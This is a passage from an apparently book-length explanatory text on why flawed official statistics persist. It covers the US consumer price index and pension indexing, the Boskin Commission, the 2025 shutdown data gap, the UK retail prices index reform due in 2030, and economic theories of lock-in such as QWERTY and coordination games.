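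Older people spend their money differently from the households in CPI-W. In the 2005 weights, medical care made up 10.9% of spending for people aged 62 and over, compared with 5.1% for CPI-W households. The bureau calculates an experimental index for older people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Hypothetical Social Security Cost-of-Living Adjustment*, that index rose by 211% from January 1985 to January 2024, while CPI-W rose by about 188%. A pension that followed the older people's index over those 39 years would be about 8% larger than one that followed CPI-W (3.11 ÷ 2.88 = 1.08).

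The experimental index is good evidence that wage earners are the wrong population to measure, but it is weaker evidence about the size or even the direction of the error, so it doesn't establish that pensions are too low. It uses the same prices from the same shops as the official index and changes only the weights, which come from a small sample. More than a fifth of Social Security beneficiaries are under 62. The rent that homeowners forgo by living in their own homes makes up 28.8% of the index, although about two-thirds of older owners have no mortgage.

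### The Boskin Commission

In January 1995 Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told Congress that the index overstated inflation by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year, and that correcting this could save the government $150 billion over five years. The Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists under Michael Boskin of Stanford University to investigate. In their December 1996 report, they estimated that the index overstated increases in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6.

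| Source of overstatement | Points a year | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers switch between categories, such as beef and chicken | 0.15 | The bureau's comparisons of two formulas, 1988 to 1995 |
| Shoppers switch within a category, such as between kinds of apple | 0.25 | The bureau's research on how to average individual prices |
| New and better products | 0.60 | Studies of some products, and judgement for others |
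| Shoppers move to cheaper stores | 0.10 | A study of food and fuel, extended to 40% of the index |
| Total | 1.10 | |

To estimate the largest item, the commission went through 27 categories of spending. It had good evidence that the index missed falling prices early in a product's life. Room air conditioners were selling widely in 1951 but did not enter the index until 1964, and mobile phones were still missing in 1996, when Americans were using about 36 million of them. For health care, the commission drew on a study of heart attacks, which found that the price of treatment had risen by 3.3% a year, but that an index that also valued the extra years of life fell by 1.1% a year. A study of cataract surgery found a similar gap. Based on this and other evidence, the commission assumed an overstatement of 3% a year for doctors and hospitals.

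Elsewhere the commission had little evidence. It asked how much shoppers would pay to have today's choice of fruit and vegetables rather than that of thirty years earlier, and suggested 20%, or 0.6% a year. Produce was only 1.3% of the index, so this guess added less than 0.01 points to the total. A similar guess about housing quality added more, about 0.07 points, because housing had a weight of 28%. The commission thought that apartments had improved by 10% over 40 years in ways that the index missed.

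The Bureau of Labor Statistics replied that the commission had cited no studies for some of its quality estimates and had not explained how it arrived at them. The bureau analyzed two categories, produce and motor fuel, and concluded that the commission had overstated the bias in both. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, some economists thought the bureau already adjusted so much for quality that it might be overestimating improvements. Projecting a large bias back for a century or more also makes nineteenth-century Americans look implausibly poor. The commission acknowledged this and suggested that the index might have understated rents before 1973.

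The commission could fairly reply to the charge of guesswork that earlier researchers were also guessing when they assumed no bias in categories nobody had studied. Others could use the bureau's data to repeat the calculations behind the 0.4 points the commission attributed to substitution, but much of the 0.6 points it attributed to quality depended on how far one trusted five economists to extend a few studies to the rest of the economy. About half of that 0.6 came from health care and home electronics, where the studies were strongest.

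The estimate was hard to treat as purely technical because so much money depended on it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a bias of 1.1 points would add $691 billion to the national debt by 2006. The commission advised Congress to consider subtracting some or all of the bias from annual increases in benefits and tax brackets. A proposal to cut the annual benefit increase by half a point had already won 46 votes in the Senate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposal to Trim Inflation Index Meets an Eager, and Wary, Congress*. Congress did not adopt the commission's suggestion.

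### Changes to the index, taxes and pensions

The bureau went ahead with changes it could make itself. In January 1999 it began using a geometric mean to average prices within most categories, a formula that became the subject of a long dispute in Britain. The formula assumes that when the price of one kind of apple rises 10%, shoppers buy roughly 10% less of it and so spend the same amount on it as before. The change applied to about 61% of consumer spending, and the bureau expected it to lower measured inflation by about 0.2 points a year.

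In August 2002 the bureau introduced the *chained* index, which also accounts for people switching between categories. It weights each price change by the average of the item's shares of spending before and after the change. In the beef and chicken example, this gives an increase of about 11%, the same as Fisher's formula. The commission had wanted a formula of this type for the main monthly index, but the bureau kept the older formula for that index and published the new one alongside it.

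The main reason was that data on current spending arrive late, so the bureau publishes a first estimate of the chained index, revises it, and produces a final figure up to two years later. Many users can't work with a number that changes. Before the Treasury chose an index for its inflation-protected bonds in 1997, investors told it they wanted one that the bureau would not revise. The rule against revisions gives the parties to a contract certainty, but it also preserves old errors, as it did with housing.

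From December 2001 to December 2012, CPI-U rose about 0.25 points a year faster than the chained index. That looks small, but the effect compounds. Suppose that a pension starts at $2,000 a month and inflation is 3% on one index and 2.75% on the other. After 20 years:

$2,000 × 1.03²⁰ = $3,612

$2,000 × 1.0275²⁰ = $3,441

The second pension is $171 a month lower, or 4.7%. Over the whole 20 years, the pensioner would receive about $16,000 less.

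Congress moved income tax brackets to the chained index in the 2017 tax law. The historian Mihm explains in *The Consumer Price Index Is Not Economic Reality* that brackets now rise more slowly, so people move into higher ones sooner as their incomes grow, which increases revenue. The tax system uses the index's early estimates, which shows that late data are not a decisive obstacle to using it.

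Social Security pensions still follow CPI-W. The Congressional Research Service's *Alternative Inflation Measures for the Social Security Cost-of-Living Adjustment (COLA)* describes proposals to switch to the chained index, which would probably mean smaller increases, or to an index for older people, which would probably mean larger ones. Between 2001 and 2006, the average yearly increase would have been 2.32% with the chained index and 2.92% with the older people's index, compared with the actual average of 2.70%.

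The flaw in CPI-W is well known and the bureau already produces alternatives, but critics disagree about whether pensions rise too fast or too slowly, which weakens the case for calling the index locked in. *Social Security Cost-of-Living Adjustments and the Consumer Price Index* suggests that the two errors are roughly equal in size, so an index that corrected both might stay close to CPI-W and change pensions very little. Changing the index is also politically harder for pensions than for taxes. Pensioners can see a smaller increase in their monthly payments, but few taxpayers know where their bracket would have been under the old index, and the 2017 law that changed the tax index also cut most people's taxes.

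### The missing month of October 2025

The government shutdown that left a gap in the unemployment series also stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting prices from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The bureau published no overall index for October. It needed October prices to calculate November's index, so it used September's in their place. The bureau's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that the treatment of rents was more complicated.

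The bureau divides its sample of rented homes into six groups and visits one each month, so it sees each home twice a year. It turns the six-month change in rent into a monthly one by taking the sixth root. For October, it reused the rents that the same group had paid in April, which implied no increase at all. If rents were in fact rising by 0.25% a month, the rent index would have been about 0.25% too low from October onwards. In April 2026 the bureau visited that group again and took the sixth root of a full year's change:

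(1.0025¹²)^(1/6) = 1.0025² ≈ 1.005

April's recorded increase would therefore be 0.5%, twice the normal amount, which brings the index back to the right level. Until then, housing inflation probably looked lower than it was, as Graham points out in *April Housing Inflation Data Fills in The Dots That Went Missing*.

The bureau knew that its method was unrealistic, and described unchanged prices in a later article as "an unlikely economic reality". It could have made a better estimate of October's rents from their recent trend, but it accepted a temporary error that it could explain. Its documented rule for missing data is to carry the last price forward when it has no similar prices to use. Changing the rule would have required public notice, a comment period and new software, and people might have seen an improvised estimate as manipulation. The commissioner had been dismissed two months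 earlier over claims of rigged figures, which can only have strengthened the concern about appearing to manipulate the data.

It was mostly luck that the shutdown did not affect pensions. The increase for 2027 is based on the change in prices between July–September 2025, which ended the day before the shutdown, and July–September 2026, by which time the rent index had recovered. A shutdown in August would have removed data for one of the three months that the formula needs.

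The gap in spending data will take longer to deal with. The Census Bureau, which surveys household spending for the index, collected nothing in October or November 2025 and resumed on 5 December. The statistics bureau uses this survey to update the weights in the basket. In 2026 it considered three remedies: giving more weight to the households it did interview, estimating spending for the missing ones, and modelling the totals for broader groups. It also asked two panels of outside experts to discuss the options at public meetings in May.

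## The UK retail prices index, 1947 to 2030

Britain's retail prices index (RPI) overstates inflation, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces it, has said so for more than a decade. The correction is not due until February 2030, mainly because the government sold bonds whose payments depend on the index. An earlier British index also stayed in use long after it was widely known to be out of date.

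### The 1914 basket

Britain's official cost of living index began in July 1914 with food prices and added a few other goods a year later. The food weights came from a 1904 survey of nearly 2,000 urban working-class families. Food made up 60% of the index, and alcohol was left out. *Is there anything real about real wages?*, Searle's history of the index, reports that by 1922 about 3 million workers had agreements tying their pay to it.

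In 1918 a government committee concluded that using the index to measure the actual cost of living "cannot be defended". Employers complained that the index was too high, and unions that it was too low. In 1931 two of the government's economic advisers asked the cabinet for a new survey. The unions and the Minister of Labour agreed, but the main employers' federation objected, and the cabinet put off the decision because it feared disturbing industrial relations.

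Searle suggests that the government also put off a new survey to save money. Food prices fell faster than other prices between 1920 and 1934, so the heavy weight on food pulled the index down, and wages with it. In 1924 the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, estimated that a five-point fall would save £1.25 million a year on the civil service alone. The government announced a new survey only in 1936, after the index had started to rise. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

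The survey found that food took 38.8% of working-class spending, but war broke out before officials could use the results. Prices jumped and miners asked for more pay. Ministers wanted to separate wages from the index, but the unions refused. In January 1940 officials advised concentrating subsidies on the few goods in the index to hold down wages at the lowest cost. The 1941 budget promised to keep the index at 125% to 130% of its pre-war level. By then the government had spent about £80 million on food subsidies, a minister told Parliament that September (Hansard).

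This was an early case of reactivity, since the government chose which goods to subsidise partly by whether the index counted them. Subsidised food did cost less, so the index recorded those prices correctly. But the prices of goods outside the index rose faster, and it became a poor guide to prices in general. A review in 1943 called the index obsolete but advised against replacing it, because a wider basket would reveal the true extent of inflation and cost too much to subsidise.

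By 1947 food subsidies cost £1 million a day, and the government wanted to limit them. Ending them would have raised the index by 20.5% with the old weights, and wages would have followed. With weights from the pre-war survey, the increase would have been 10.5%. That June, an interim index that gave food a weight of 34.8% replaced the old one. Its successor was named the RPI in January 1956, and statisticians have updated the weights every year since 1962.

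### Carli and Jevons

Updating the weights left another early choice in place. Before statisticians can weight shirts against bread, they have to combine the prices of shirts from many shops. They rarely know how many shirts each shop sells, so they take an unweighted average of the price changes. For much of its basket, the RPI uses a formula named after the eighteenth-century Italian economist Gian Rinaldo Carli, which is the arithmetic mean of the price ratios. The newer consumer prices index (CPI), which Britain first published in 1997 to allow comparisons across Europe, mostly uses the Jevons formula, which is the geometric mean. If *r* is each new price divided by the old one, and there are *n* prices:

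Carli = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) ÷ n

Jevons = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

In an invented example, one shirt goes from £10 to £20 and back to £10, while another goes from £20 to £10 and back to £20.

| | Year 1 to year 2 | Year 2 to year 3 | Both steps multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carli | (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25 | (0.5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Jevons | √(2 × 0.5) = 1 | √(0.5 × 2) = 1 | 1 |

Both shirts end at their original prices, but the chained Carli index shows a 56% rise. Jevons shows none.

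The Carli formula can correctly measure the change in a fixed basket's cost over one step, but it can go wrong over the next. Suppose a shopper spends £20 on each of two kinds of shirt in year 1, buying two of the first and one of the second. In year 2 the same three shirts cost £50, up from £40, so Carli's 25% rise is exactly right for that basket. Their cost then falls back to £40, but the formula records another rise because it assumes she spent equal amounts on each kind in year 2.

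ONS (2018), an account of the index's shortcomings, accepts that people can construct examples to favour any of the formulas. It argues against Carli because of how the formula behaves with real prices. Carli can never give a lower figure than Jevons, and the gap grows as price changes become more varied. A United Nations guide advises statisticians to avoid Carli. Canada gave it up in 1978, and by 2012 Britain was the only one of 28 European countries still using it in a national index.

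### The clothing change of 2010

In 2010 the ONS began collecting more clothing prices and matching them better to what people bought. It intended this as a routine improvement, but the change raised the effect of the formula from about 0.5 to about 0.9 percentage points a year. Carli does worst when prices vary a lot, as clothing prices do because of sales and changing fashions. For about 20 kinds of clothing, the Carli index more than doubled between January 2010 and January 2018, while the typical price rose by no more than about half. The Jevons index, using the same prices, stayed fairly close to the typical price.

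Some users think the clothing change was the only serious fault. Simon Briscoe told the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee that the index was "fundamentally fine" and that the numbers had not been right since 2010. ONS disagrees and lists other problems. For about 8% of the basket, the RPI uses house prices to stand in for the cost of keeping homes in good condition, but house prices include land, which doesn't wear out. The index also excludes the richest 4% of households and some of the poorest pensioners, about 12% of households in total.

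The ONS prefers CPIH, a version of the CPI that includes homeowners' housing costs, measured by what similar homes would cost to rent. In 2018 annual RPI inflation was about one percentage point higher than CPIH inflation, and the RPI's formula accounted for roughly 0.7 points of the gap. The TUC, the federation of British unions, still favours the RPI as closer to the public's experience. Its argument is reasonable on housing, since families with mortgages do pay the interest that the RPI counts, but this doesn't justify the formula.

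### Bonds linked to the index

In 1981 the government began selling index-linked gilts, bonds whose interest and final repayment rise with the RPI. If the index goes from 200 to 300 over the life of a £100 bond, the holder gets back £150. Oliver and Rutterford note in *Index-linked gilts and the end of RPI* that the Bank of England opposed the idea. The RPI was an obvious choice because people thought it was a good measure of the cost of living and state pensions already followed it.

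The terms of the bonds protected buyers in case someone changed the index. The High Court's *BT Pension Scheme Trustees Limited & Ors (R on the application of)* (2022), the judgment in a later case about the RPI, sets out how these terms developed:

- **1981 to 2002:** If the Bank of England judged that a change to the index was fundamental and would materially harm bondholders, they could demand early repayment.
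- **2002 to 2005:** New bonds had no right to early repayment. The Chancellor could choose a later index that continued to measure retail prices.
- **From 2005:** The Chancellor could choose a replacement only if the RPI ceased to be published.

A 2007 law then created the UK Statistics Authority, an independent body that oversees the ONS, and required it to publish the RPI every month. No other statistic has this protection. Before changing how it calculates the index, the Authority must ask the Bank of England whether the change is fundamental and would harm holders of the oldest bonds. If the Bank decides that it is and would, the Authority needs the Chancellor's consent.

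A change that raises the index, as the clothing change did, needs no consent under the law because it cannot hurt bondholders, but a downward correction does need consent. The head of the ONS later told the Authority's board that this asymmetry was itself a source of statistical bias.

### The decision to leave the formula alone

In October 2012 the ONS consulted the public on three options for replacing the Carli formula, for clothing alone or more widely, and a fourth option of no change. The following January the National Statistician, who runs the ONS, recommended no change. She said the ONS would not choose Carli for a new index, but users valued continuity for long-term contracts and bonds. An advisory committee had thought Jevons would balance users' needs better.

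Two months later the UK Statistics Authority (2013) reassessed the RPI and withdrew its status as a National Statistic, the official mark of quality. The Authority's code of practice required methods that met international standards, and the RPI did not meet them because of the decision to keep Carli. The ONS also started publishing RPIJ, a version of the RPI that used Jevons instead of Carli.

All three conditions for lock-in were now met. Officials had acknowledged the flaw. The ONS was producing an alternative every month from the same prices, so neither a lack of data nor a lack of money prevented a switch. The stated reason for keeping the old formula was that bonds, pensions and contracts relied on it. Nobody had yet asked the Chancellor for consent, but the Chancellor's power of veto may have had an effect anyway. In Hansard's *Inflation Debate* (2019), Lord Forsyth, who chaired the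 Lords committee, reported the Authority's chair as saying there was no point in asking because the Chancellor would refuse.

People kept using the RPI after it lost its official status. In an independent review in 2015, the economist Paul Johnson recommended keeping it only where contracts required it, and said the government should work towards ending its use. The ONS dropped RPIJ in 2017, partly because it confused users and shared some of the RPI's other faults.

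Meanwhile, in 2011, the government had moved benefits, public pensions and tax thresholds to the CPI, which usually rises more slowly, but kept rail fares and interest on student loans tied to the RPI. Forecasters expected the switch to save £5.8 billion a year on benefits and pensions by 2014–15. The journalist Chris Giles told a UK Parliament committee that the government tended to use the CPI when paying money and the RPI when collecting it, with index-linked gilts as the big exception. The Lords committee called this "index shopping". Being able to choose between the indexes gave the government less reason to repair the RPI, which brought in more money from fares and student loans.

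### Why the correction waits until 2030

In January 2019 the Lords committee warned that the Authority risked breaching its legal duty by refusing to correct an error it admitted. According to WiredGov's *Retail Price Index must be fixed, says Lords Committee* (2019), the committee estimated that the clothing change alone had raised the RPI by 0.3 points, at the expense of commuters and students.

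The Authority's board changed its position at a meeting the next month. It recommended that Parliament end the RPI and that, in the meantime, the ONS calculate it with the methods and data of CPIH. The board thought it would be arbitrary to repair only the clothing prices when it also knew how to fix the other faults. The Bank of England ruled that the change would be fundamental and would harm holders of the oldest bonds, so the Authority had to ask the Chancellor for consent.

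In September 2019 the Chancellor, Sajid Javid, declined to abolish the index or to allow the change before 2025. His successor, Rishi Sunak, decided in 2020 to withhold consent until the last of the oldest bonds matured in 2030. In a letter to Sunak on 20 November 2020, Sir David Norgrove replied for the Authority that he regretted the decision (Norgrove, 2020).

The last bond with a right to early repayment has a face value of about £4.8 billion before inflation is added, according to Cbonds' *United Kingdom Bonds, Index-linked Gilt 4.125% 22jul2030, GBP*. The whole index-linked market is worth £620 billion, according to interactive investor's *How inflation-linked gilts work*. HM Treasury and UK Statistics Authority's *A Response to the Consultation on the Reform to Retail Prices Index* (2020) reports that investors thought holders would be very unlikely to use the right, because the early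 repayment would be far below the bond's market price. The delay therefore mostly helped the owners of other bonds, which had no such right.

The bond matures in July 2030, but the index can change that February because the final payment will depend on the RPI for November 2029. Payments on the oldest bonds follow the index with an eight-month lag, as the UK Debt Management Office's *How to calculate cash flows on index-linked gilts* explains.

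The ONS will join the new method to the old series with a *chain link*, which applies the new growth rate to the old level. If the RPI stands at 265.5 in January and prices rise by 0.6% on CPIH methods, February's figure is

265.5 × 1.006 = 267.1

Monthly growth in the two indexes will match immediately, and annual growth will match after a year. The RPI will not fall to the level it would have reached without the flaw, because past overstatement will remain in the index, as it did after the American housing error of the 1970s.

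### Who gains and who loses

| Option | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the RPI alone | Bondholders and people with RPI-linked pensions | Taxpayers, rail passengers, people with student loans and employers who fund RPI-linked pensions |
| Use CPIH methods from 2025 | People and organisations that make RPI-linked payments | Bondholders and people with RPI-linked pensions |
| Use CPIH methods from 2030 | The same payers, but five years later | The same recipients, who keep the higher payments until then |
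| Use CPIH methods plus a fixed margin | Recipients, who lose little or nothing | Payers, who go on paying for the old flaw |

A small yearly gap compounds into a large sum over the life of a long bond, as it does for American pensions. If inflation is 3% a year on the old RPI and 2% on CPIH, a payment due in 20 years will be about 18% smaller if it is linked to CPIH. Across all bonds maturing after 2030, the pension funds that later went to court put the loss at £90 billion to £100 billion. Bondholders' losses are savings for the taxpayer, which Oliver and Rutterford cite as an estimated £2 billion a year.

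Many pension funds both held RPI-linked bonds and owed RPI-linked pensions. A fund with enough of these bonds may end up no worse off, because its debts shrink with its assets, but its pensioners lose an estimated 4% to 9% of their lifetime benefits. If a fund holds RPI-linked bonds but owes CPI-linked pensions, its assets lose value and it owes as much as before. The BT scheme, which had both kinds of pension, estimated that the value of its assets would fall by £3.7 billion and that of its RPI-linked pensions by £2.8 billion, leaving a gap of about £1 billion.

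Many respondents to the 2020 consultation proposed the fixed margin in the last row. They pointed to LIBOR, a flawed interest rate that banks used in loan contracts. Lenders switching to a better rate planned to add the typical difference between the two rates to existing contracts, so that neither side gained from the switch. The Authority replied that LIBOR was a rate for financial contracts, whereas the RPI was meant to measure inflation, and that adding a margin to it had no statistical basis.

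That is a good reason to keep the margin out of the index, but the government could have added it to the bond payments instead. Taxpayers would then have compensated bondholders, and rail passengers and students would still have got the corrected index. Investors asked for this too, but the Chancellor refused because the bonds promised payments linked to the RPI and would still provide them.

### Were bondholders entitled to the old index?

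The trustees of the BT, Ford and Marks and Spencer pension schemes challenged the 2020 decisions in court. Stapleton reports in *High Court dismisses judicial review into decision to replace RPI* that the schemes had £83 billion of assets between them. The trustees had a reasonable grievance. The pensions regulator encouraged funds to match their promises with suitable bonds, and the only inflation-linked bonds the government sold were tied to the RPI. In 2013 officials had kept the Carli formula partly to meet bondholders' expectations. The Lords committee called the extra payments to bondholders an "unwarranted windfall", but anyone who bought the bonds after 2013 probably paid a higher price because they expected the RPI to keep running above the CPI.

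On the other hand, the bonds named an index without fixing how statisticians should calculate it. The ONS and its predecessors had changed the index many times, for example by adding foreign holidays in 1993 and revising the treatment of car prices in 2012. Investors who bought before 2010 did so when the formula effect was smaller, and gained from its increase without paying for it. If they were entitled to the index as it stood when they bought, they should have given that gain back.

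Mr Justice Holgate dismissed the case on 1 September 2022. He held that Parliament had not fixed any feature of the RPI, so the Authority could adopt another index's methods in full. The trustees had already accepted that the Authority could lawfully replace Carli with Jevons, which would remove most of the gap. He also reasoned that if the flaw had made the index too low, the people who gained from the error would have had no right to be consulted before the Authority corrected it.

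The judge also ruled that the Authority was right to consider only statistical matters, and not who would win or lose. In 2013, by contrast, officials kept the formula for the sake of bondholders and pension funds without weighing the cost to everyone else. Under the ruling, people who put an index in a contract bear the risk that it will change. The trustees said they were disappointed and that the Authority had not consulted properly. The judge refused permission to appeal, and BT Pension Scheme's *RPI Judicial Review update* (2022) announced that the trustees would not take the case further.

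### The RPI in 2026

The RPI still determines the payments on every index-linked gilt and on many private pensions, ground rents and infrastructure contracts. It also helps determine the interest on student loans and the yearly increases in some taxes, including the February 2026 rise in alcohol duty. The government promised in 2018 not to introduce new uses, but it has continued to sell bonds linked to the index. The UK Debt Management Office's *Issue of Government Stock* (2025) announced another £1.25 billion of a bond that matures in 2031, after the change.

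The date and method of the 2030 change are settled. The Bank of England has confirmed that a change in 2030 will not harm holders of the oldest bonds, so the Authority will not need the Chancellor's consent. According to the pension funds' evidence, investors have already repriced bonds to allow for the change. This is an advantage of announcing the date almost ten years ahead, and the makers of AI indices could do the same. The ONS will stop publishing the RPI's component indexes, such as the one for food, and has listed replacements.

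Experts still disagree about the replacement. The Royal Statistical Society "strongly disagrees" with using CPIH and would rather align the RPI with the Household Costs Indices, a newer set of measures designed to reflect what different kinds of household pay. The 2007 law still requires the Authority to publish the RPI. After 2030 the ONS will calculate the RPI separately from CPIH, and each time the ONS improves CPIH, the Authority will have to decide whether to change the RPI too.

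## Why flawed measures persist: explanations since 1985

Index-linked bonds explain most of the delay in correcting Britain's RPI, but they don't explain why GDP excludes unpaid cooking or why the US unemployment rate excludes discouraged workers. Since 1985 economists, historians and political scientists have offered more general explanations of why an inferior standard can last, the earliest of which came from the study of machines.

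### Keyboards and competing technologies

The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the American printer Christopher Sholes spent six years from 1867 improving his machine, and rearranged its keys into something close to today's QWERTY layout to stop the type bars from jamming. Other designs soon avoided the jams altogether. Some had a more sensible keyboard, with the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which can spell over 70% of English words. But when touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, its teachers used QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer it too.

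David names three conditions that locked the layout in:

- **Technical interrelatedness:** A typewriter is worth more to an office if it can hire people trained on that layout.
- **Economies of scale:** The more people use a layout, the cheaper it becomes for the next typist or employer to choose it.
- **Investment that is hard to reverse:** Typists could not easily relearn their skill, but manufacturers could cheaply rearrange the keys, so the machines adapted to the typists.

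A process is *path dependent* if events in its distant past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on how it ends. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, turned this idea into a model. In its simplest version, as Puffert describes it in *Path Dependence*, some people prefer technology A by 2 points and others prefer B by 2 points. Each technology also gains 1 point for every ten people who have adopted it. If A happens to get more than 20 adoptions ahead, even the people who prefer B choose A, so B never catches up.

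Neither technology is better overall in that version. In another, B is better if enough people use it:

| Earlier adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next adopter | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Value of B to the next adopter | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

The first person would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so she chooses A. That makes A slightly more attractive to the next person, while B stays at 4. Everyone chooses A, although after 100 adoptions B would have been worth 34 and A only 20.

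GDP fits this account fairly well. Most countries had no national accounts of their own in the 1940s, and each one that adopted the American and British definitions made them more useful to the next. Timing also mattered, because Phyllis Deane's second book came out too late to influence the first UN standard. David (1994) later extended the theory to institutions in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, where he likened the codes that organisations use to share information to long-lasting equipment. Industry classifications and survey questionnaires are codes of this kind.

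Unemployment fits less well. The gainful-worker rule had been in use for more than fifty years and was the basis of an international standard, but statisticians had replaced both by 1947.

### Would a better standard win anyway?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that *remediable* errors are common, meaning cases where people know of a feasible alternative that is worth more than it costs to adopt, and still don't adopt it. They accept that early choices can last a long time, but some do no harm, and others turn out badly for reasons that nobody could have foreseen.

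They argue that Arthur's table leaves out anyone who could profit from fixing the problem. A company that owns technology B can pay the first user more than the 6 points she loses by choosing it, and recover the money from later users. Buyers may also choose B because they expect others to. Sony's Betamax video recorder went on sale in the United States about two years before the rival VHS format, but VHS was outselling it within months of launching there because VHS tapes recorded for longer.

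Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the evidence on keyboards. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the alternative Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. *Path Dependence* (1998) reports that August Dvorak himself supervised the Navy study. According to Puffert, other studies they cite put the advantage of Dvorak's keyboard at no more than 2% to 6%. Puffert adds that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how typing lessons helped QWERTY to win.

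Railway gauge may be a better example than the keyboard. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which the engineer George Stephenson took from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, although engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge.

The objection is weaker for official statistics because nobody owns a definition of unemployment. Liebowitz and Margolis largely concede this, writing that outside markets there is no full equivalent of the entrepreneur who gets rich by selling a better solution. A statistician with a better price index can't pay bondholders to accept it. But rules that nobody owns can still improve, since Liebowitz and Margolis also cite research on American states' laws for limited liability companies, which found that the laws became more alike without the first version of a provision being especially likely to spread.

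The three statistics give mixed results. The bureau could change how the US price index treated housing without anyone else's agreement, but it took more than twenty years to do so after the Stigler committee's proposal. Two expert reviews concluded that counting discouraged workers would not improve the unemployment measure, so it isn't clear that there was an error to fix.

The RPI is the clearest remediable error, because the ONS already had a version without the Carli formula and the direct cost of switching was small. Bondholders would have lost money from the switch, but most of it would have gone to taxpayers, making it a transfer rather than a cost to the country as a whole.

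### Why official numbers are hard to challenge

A measure can also survive because few people can produce a different one. In *Trust in Numbers*, a history of quantification first published in 1995, Porter (2020) asks why numbers have such prestige in government, business and research. In a passage that Coyle quotes, he observes that once numbers are official "they become increasingly real", because newspapers and officials can do little to rework a published figure and so treat it as a black box.

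The 1930s unemployment figures support him, if Darby was right that even the bureau that published them had forgotten about the relief workers. A critic who wanted a different count of current unemployment would have needed to interview tens of thousands of households.

People have often challenged official numbers. During the Second World War, American unions published their own estimate of inflation, and in 1961 a magazine article led to a presidential review of the unemployment rate. Each time, the critics got an investigation but not the measure they wanted. Lack of data does not fully explain why official measures persist, since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes alternative unemployment rates that have not displaced the official one.

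### Statistical standards as a coordination game

Coyle modelled the choice of a statistical standard as a game between countries. Each country's statistical agency either keeps the old standard or switches to a new one that everyone agrees is better. Switching gets easier as more agencies do it, because they can share the work of developing concepts and collecting data, and because critics of the new standard have less influence. An agency that stays out may also lose its say in how the new standard develops. The game is in *equilibrium* when no country can do better by changing its choice alone.

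Suppose there are ten agencies. Switching brings each one a benefit of 5 and costs 9, minus 1 for each other agency that has switched. If *k* others have switched, an agency's gain is

5 − (9 − *k*) = *k* − 4

| Other agencies that have switched | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Gain from switching | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

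This game has two equilibria, one in which no agency has switched and one in which all ten have. An agency that switches alone loses 4, so none does. Once all ten have switched, each gains 5 and would give that up by going back. Every agency prefers the new standard, but they can't reach it by switching one at a time, because each of the first four would lose and the fifth would only break even.

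If five agencies move together, each breaks even at once. The sixth then gains 1 by joining them, the seventh gains 2, and soon all ten have switched. The five form a *tipping set*, a group large enough that everyone else wants to follow. Coyle took this idea from Heal and Kunreuther, in *Social Reinforcement*, who worked out the smallest such set for games of this type. In her version, the set needs *k* members, where *k* is the smallest whole number for which

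*k* × (what each extra switcher adds to the others' gain) + (gain from switching alone) > 0

Here that is *k* × 1 − 4 > 0, so *k* is 5.

Coyle treats all countries as equal in this calculation but expects that fewer would be needed if large ones switched early. Suppose that one large country's switch raises every other country's gain from switching by 3 instead of 1. That country and two ordinary ones would be enough, because the next agency would gain 3 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 1. The large country would be 2 worse off until more agencies switched, so it would switch only if it cared about the result or expected others to follow. The United States was in roughly this position when it made reporting GNP part of the Marshall Plan.

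The model also helps explain why attempts to replace GDP as the headline figure have failed. It assumes that everyone agrees on what the new standard would be. If five countries adopt five different dashboards, none of them makes switching easier for the others. Coyle thinks a shared economic theory could provide that agreement, as Keynes's did in the 1940s. In 2016 she was hopeful that a large enough coalition might form, but ten years later the UN's expert group still could not agree on a headline figure.

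Coyle does not estimate the costs and benefits, so the model shows how countries could get stuck but not how many would have to move. The model also explains little about the RPI. Britain was almost alone in Europe in using the Carli formula, so wanting to match other countries would have been a reason to drop it.

### Four norms that slow revision

The statisticians who write international standards often know that their figures are poor. In *The national accounting paradox*, Mügge and Linsi (2021) investigated why these statisticians don't change the standards. They interviewed about two dozen leading statisticians and searched the archives of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), concentrating on the balance of payments, which records a country's trade and financial dealings with the rest of the world.

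These figures have serious problems. In 2014 the Netherlands recorded $165.6 billion of goods exports to Germany, while Germany recorded $96.6 billion of goods imports from the Netherlands. An IMF study looked at foreign direct investment, which is meant to capture lasting stakes in foreign companies, and compared both countries' figures for 1,805 pairs of countries. In 44% of the pairs, one country's figure was at least twice the other's. Nearly 40% of foreign direct investment worldwide may be "phantom" investment that passes through corporate shells.

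Mügge and Linsi attribute the lack of reform to four professional norms, each of which is sensible by itself.

*Comparability* means countries should measure things the same way, so they have to agree before the standard can change. Since 2008 the OECD has asked governments to separate new factories and offices from takeovers and from money passing through shell companies. Progress has been slow, and international databases can't include the new figures while only a few countries report them.

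*Continuity* means keeping a series unbroken over time. In 1967 Britain's statistical office agreed with the IMF that investment figures should ideally show where money ultimately came from or went. But it did not think this was achievable in practice, and warned that moving only partway would cause "serious discontinuities, from which we might lose more than we should gain".

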